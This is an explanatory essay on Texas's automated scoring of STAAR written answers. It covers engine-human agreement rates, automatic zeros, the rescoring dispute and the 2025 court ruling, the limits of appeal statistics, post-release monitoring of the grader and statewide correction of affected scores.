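Texas scores millions of answers a year on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The results help determine the A to F rating of every public school and district. Low ratings can lead to school closures and state intervention, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). The state began automated scoring in December 2023.

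STAAR has two kinds of written answer. Short answers are worth 1 or 2 points and appear in reading, science (including biology) and social studies tests. Extended answers are essays and appear only in reading and English tests. Markers score them for ideas and language on a five-point rubric, which becomes ten points in the reported score.

Teachers first agree on sample answers for each score level. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how markers practise on such answers and have to pass a qualifying set. The contractor trains the engine separately for each question and retrains it on the current year's answers. The engine scores every answer to the English-language tests, and at least a quarter also go to people, whose score is final. People score all the Spanish-language tests.

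In spring 2024, people scored 27.8% of the 6.5 million short answers in the reading tests and 29.2% of the 3.2 million essays. Roughly one answer in ten went to human scorers at random, to check the engine. Others went to them because the engine's confidence was low or the answer had unusual features, such as words absent from the engine's training answers.

The random sample gives the best evidence about short answers. On the one-point questions, which asked students to rewrite sentences, two people gave the same score to 94% of answers on average, and the engine matched the final human score on 96%. On the two-point reading questions, which are closer to the carbon monoxide question, the averages were 76% and 79%. The engine matched human scores less often on the essays. For ideas, scored from 0 to 6, it matched the human total on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade. The agency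 has no comparable figure for agreement between people on that scale.

These comparisons leave out answers that received a zero under fixed rules without being read by a person. The rules cover blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of fewer than nine words, and essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the test. In spring 2024 they gave a zero to about 2% of short answers and 10% of essays.

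### The dispute over rescoring

Many educators learned about the engine late. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency mentioned its interest to lawmakers in August 2022 and announced the change in autumn 2023, but released details only in December, when the change took effect. Superintendents then noticed many zeros on written answers. Stephanie Elizalde, who heads the Dallas school district, told NBC DFW that between 45% and 50% were scoring zero, depending on the grade.

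A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. The state charges $50 but waives the fee if the score changes, and the score can't go down. In 2025 Dallas sent in 5,420 tests, and 35% came back with higher scores. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), a *Dallas Morning News* story reprinted in the Longview News-Journal, reports that at one high school 22 of 59 tests gained points and seven students went from failing English to passing. One could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, and another had room for an advanced class instead of remedial English.

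The results for Dallas's third-graders were much more striking. Of the district's roughly 450 third-grade tests, 85% came back with higher scores, and nearly 40% rose by four points or more on the ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted gained points.

Districts argue that such results undermine trust in the first scores, and that the state uses those scores in school ratings as if they had no margin of error. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 schools in Arlington's district received higher scores after the district had tests rescored, and that some schools' ratings rose from F to D. A group of districts had already sued in 2024, partly over automated scoring.

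A Texas court ruled against them in July 2025. It found that the state's experts had supported the engine's validity and reliability in detail. It also reasoned that rescoring shows whether a person and the engine agree, but not which is right. Andrew Ho, a Harvard education professor who advises the state on its tests, had testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement, not to the scoring system.

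The state also defends the engine on cost and speed. An agency spokesperson said in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) that scoring every answer by hand would take four to five times as many markers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. According to The Austin Chronicle, Texas had about 15,000 markers in 2023 and hired almost 10,000 fewer in 2024. The smaller workforce saves money, but it also means the state could not quickly return to marking everything by hand.

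Requests to rescore written answers in the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. The 2026 requests led to more than 13,300 higher scores. Computers had originally scored 58% of those answers and people had scored 42%. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise to media coverage and to superintendents talking to each other. Since spring 2026, districts have also been able to download their students' written answers in bulk (Texas Education Agency, 2025), which makes it easier to choose which scores to challenge.

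The state has also begun to rescore some essays without a request. The Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that, since December 2025, a person rescores a student's essay if the student's total is within one point of the next performance level. According to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, a new law, House Bill 8, requires this only from the 2027–28 school year. The rule helps students whose families and districts would never have appealed. But it applies only to essays, even if the student lost the missing point on a short answer, and it doesn't cover students who only just reached a level.

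### What appeal figures can prove

In Texas, about 28% of rescoring requests led to a higher score in 2025 and 21% in 2026. These percentages aren't error rates, because districts choose which answers to send in. Districts lose $50 if the score doesn't change, so they have good reason to pick answers that look underscored. Requests tripled between the two years, and the share probably fell because districts were sending in weaker cases.

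San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a fuller reprint of Menchaca's story, reports the state's figure that fewer than 0.5% of all written answers in the 2026 reading tests changed score. This figure treats every unchallenged answer as correctly scored, so it is a minimum for the share of answers that another marker would have raised.

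Rescoring would raise some scores even if nothing had gone wrong. In the 2024 sample, two people disagreed on 24% of the two-point short answers. If the second person's score is higher as often as it is lower, and appeals can only raise scores, rescoring a random set of human-scored answers would raise about 12% of them. For engine-scored answers the figure would be about 11%, because the engine disagreed with people on 21%. Appeals are evidence of a problem beyond ordinary disagreement only if they succeed more often than this and the way districts choose which answers to appeal can't explain the difference. The published totals combine short answers with essays, so this rough comparison isn't possible for short answers.

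The 58% figure also means little unless we know how many of the rescored answers the computer had scored first. Suppose each of the 64,489 requests covered one answer and exactly 13,300 scores rose.

| Computer's share of rescored answers | Computer's scores that rose | People's scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The engine alone scored about 72% of all written answers in the spring 2024 reading tests. If it also scored 72% of the answers that districts challenged in 2026, scores given by people rose nearly twice as often as the engine's. If it scored only half of them, the engine's scores rose more often than people's.

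The comparison would be unfair even with the missing share, because people score harder answers than the engine does. About two-thirds of the short answers people scored in 2024 were sent to them because the engine had flagged them. Two people agreed on 79% of low-confidence short answers, compared with 85% of those in the random sample, so a second person would change scores on low-confidence answers more often, whether a person or the engine had given the first score.

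The counts may also measure different things. Dallas reported sending in over 4,600 answers in 2024, while the state counted 2,758 requests in total for that spring's reading tests. One request might cover several answers, or Dallas may have counted other subjects or test dates.

The state could measure scoring accuracy much better by using the student responses it already selects at random for human scoring, because each has both an engine score and a human score. Experts could rescore 1,000 of them without seeing either score, and the state could count how often the engine and the human scorers were each right. This would also meet the court's objection, since the experts' scores would provide a standard separate from both.

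Appeals prove that some students received scores that another marker would raise, and that this sometimes decided whether they passed. They can also show where to look for a fault. The district's choice of which essays to appeal may explain some of the rise in Dallas's third-grade scores, but it doesn't explain why a much larger share rose in that grade than in the district as a whole. The agency told another district that such changes reflect the variability of scoring writing, but that doesn't explain the difference between grades either. The automatic zeros are worth checking, because in 2024 the fixed rules gave a zero to almost 16% of third-grade essays, a higher share than in any other grade. It is unknown whether such rules affected the 2025 results, but a person could read a few hundred of those essays in a day or two.

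A fairer appeals process would be free for families and would use a marker who can't see the first score. The principal of the Dallas high school doubts that many of his students' parents, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on an appeal. An institution should also record who or what gave the first score, and publish the success rates of appeals separately for short answers and essays. Scores should stay provisional until appeals are over, as the high-school STAAR results do until July.

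### Monitoring after release

After release, most answers have no human score to compare with the grader's, so the institution has to keep creating such comparisons. It can do this by mixing answers with known scores into each batch. The supplier and the staff who run the grader shouldn't know which answers these are, so that nobody can tune the grader to them.

The grader in the acceptance record gets 10% of scores wrong, so it should misgrade about ten of 100 hidden answers. The record sets the stopping point at 17 wrong scores. If the grader has not changed, about 2% of batches would set off a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 batches is about a third. If its error rate doubled to 20%, the check would catch this about 81% of the time in a single batch. An alarm should stop the release of scores while someone investigates, but it doesn't prove that the grader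 is faulty.

The hidden answers have to be new each time, because a change in how students write won't show up in the fixed set used to detect model updates. Markers therefore need to score a random sample of current answers in every round, as they do in Texas. The Texas Education Agency and its contractor reviewed four reports each day of the 2024 testing period, which covered the share of answers sent to human markers, the engine's agreement with human markers on the random sample, and its results on the answers it had flagged.

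The markers' scores need checking too, especially if the developers retrain the grader on them. In Texas, supervisors rescore a small share of the answers, and their scores replace the markers'.

A shift in the distribution of scores is an easy warning sign to check because it requires no extra marking. Suppose 30% of the 600 students in the trial earned full marks on the carbon monoxide question, and 38% of the next 400 do. The 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The cause could be better teaching, a leaked question or a more lenient grader. If markers who score a random sample of the new answers also give full marks to about 38%, the grader is unlikely to be the cause.

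The argument over zeros in Texas is about such a shift. The agency's 2024 data support its defence. In the random sample, people gave essays a zero for ideas more often than the engine did in all eight grades (21% to 47% of essays, compared with 18% to 38%). The comparison doesn't cover the automatic zeros, and it can't rule out that the markers were too harsh. The new test may also have made writing harder for some students. Jodi Pilgrim, an associate dean of education at a Texas university, told KERA News (2024) that it might partly measure how well children can type.

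The student population can change without any visible shift in scores. Language learners, the group with the least evidence, were 40 of the 600 students in the trial, or about 7%. They might make up 30% of next year's intake. The institution should compare each new intake with the students in the acceptance record, and repeat the silent trial if the two groups differ much.

Monitoring also has to continue over time. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that he mainly worries that people will stop checking over time, and that problems will then be found only when districts challenge scores. Checks are less likely to lapse if they have a named person in charge, a fixed schedule and a budget for the markers' time.

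### Correcting every affected score

A successful appeal corrects one score, but the same fault may have affected many others. Suppose a student appeals because the grader withheld the energy point for "can't get enough power out of sugar", and the marker agrees that the answer earns it. The institution should then find every answer that lost the energy point since the grader began using that rubric, correct the rubric, and regrade those answers. A person should check each score that changes.

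The state says it would do something similar. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all affected answers if the engine doesn't reproduce human scoring well enough.

Texas has already made a statewide correction for another kind of answer, one that consists of a number, a word or a phrase. In September 2026, about 27,200 students gained credit in the reading tests after content experts reviewed these answers. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that this was about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, and that nine schools and five districts received higher ratings as a result. The automated engine had not scored any of these answers, so the case is not evidence against it. But the correction reached students whether or not anyone had complained on their behalf, and it raised about twice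 as many scores as that spring's appeals.

An institution also has to decide what to do about scores that were too high. Texas never lowers a score on appeal, and Azad and colleagues report corrections only for students who had wrongly lost credit. Leaving a score too high is reasonable when the student has already relied on it and nobody else is harmed. But if students are competing for a limited number of places, an undeserved point can take a place from another student. The institution should announce its rule before it releases any scores, and send corrections to every school or employer that received the old ones.
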